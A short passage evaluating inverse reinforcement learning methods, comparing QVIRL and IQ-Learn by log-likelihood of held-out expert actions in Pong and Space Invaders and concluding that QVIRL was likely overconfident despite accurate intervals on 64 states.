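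Even without a reference, a learner can be tested on how well it predicts the expert's actions in demonstrations it has not seen. QVIRL's average log-likelihood was −2.09 in *Pong* and −5.19 in *Space Invaders*, better than IQ-Learn's −12.43 and −8.99. But each game has six actions, so guessing uniformly would score −1.79 if these figures are averages per action. A well-calibrated posterior should not do worse than guessing, so QVIRL was probably overconfident in both games. However, its intervals for the expert's action probabilities were accurate on 64 states.
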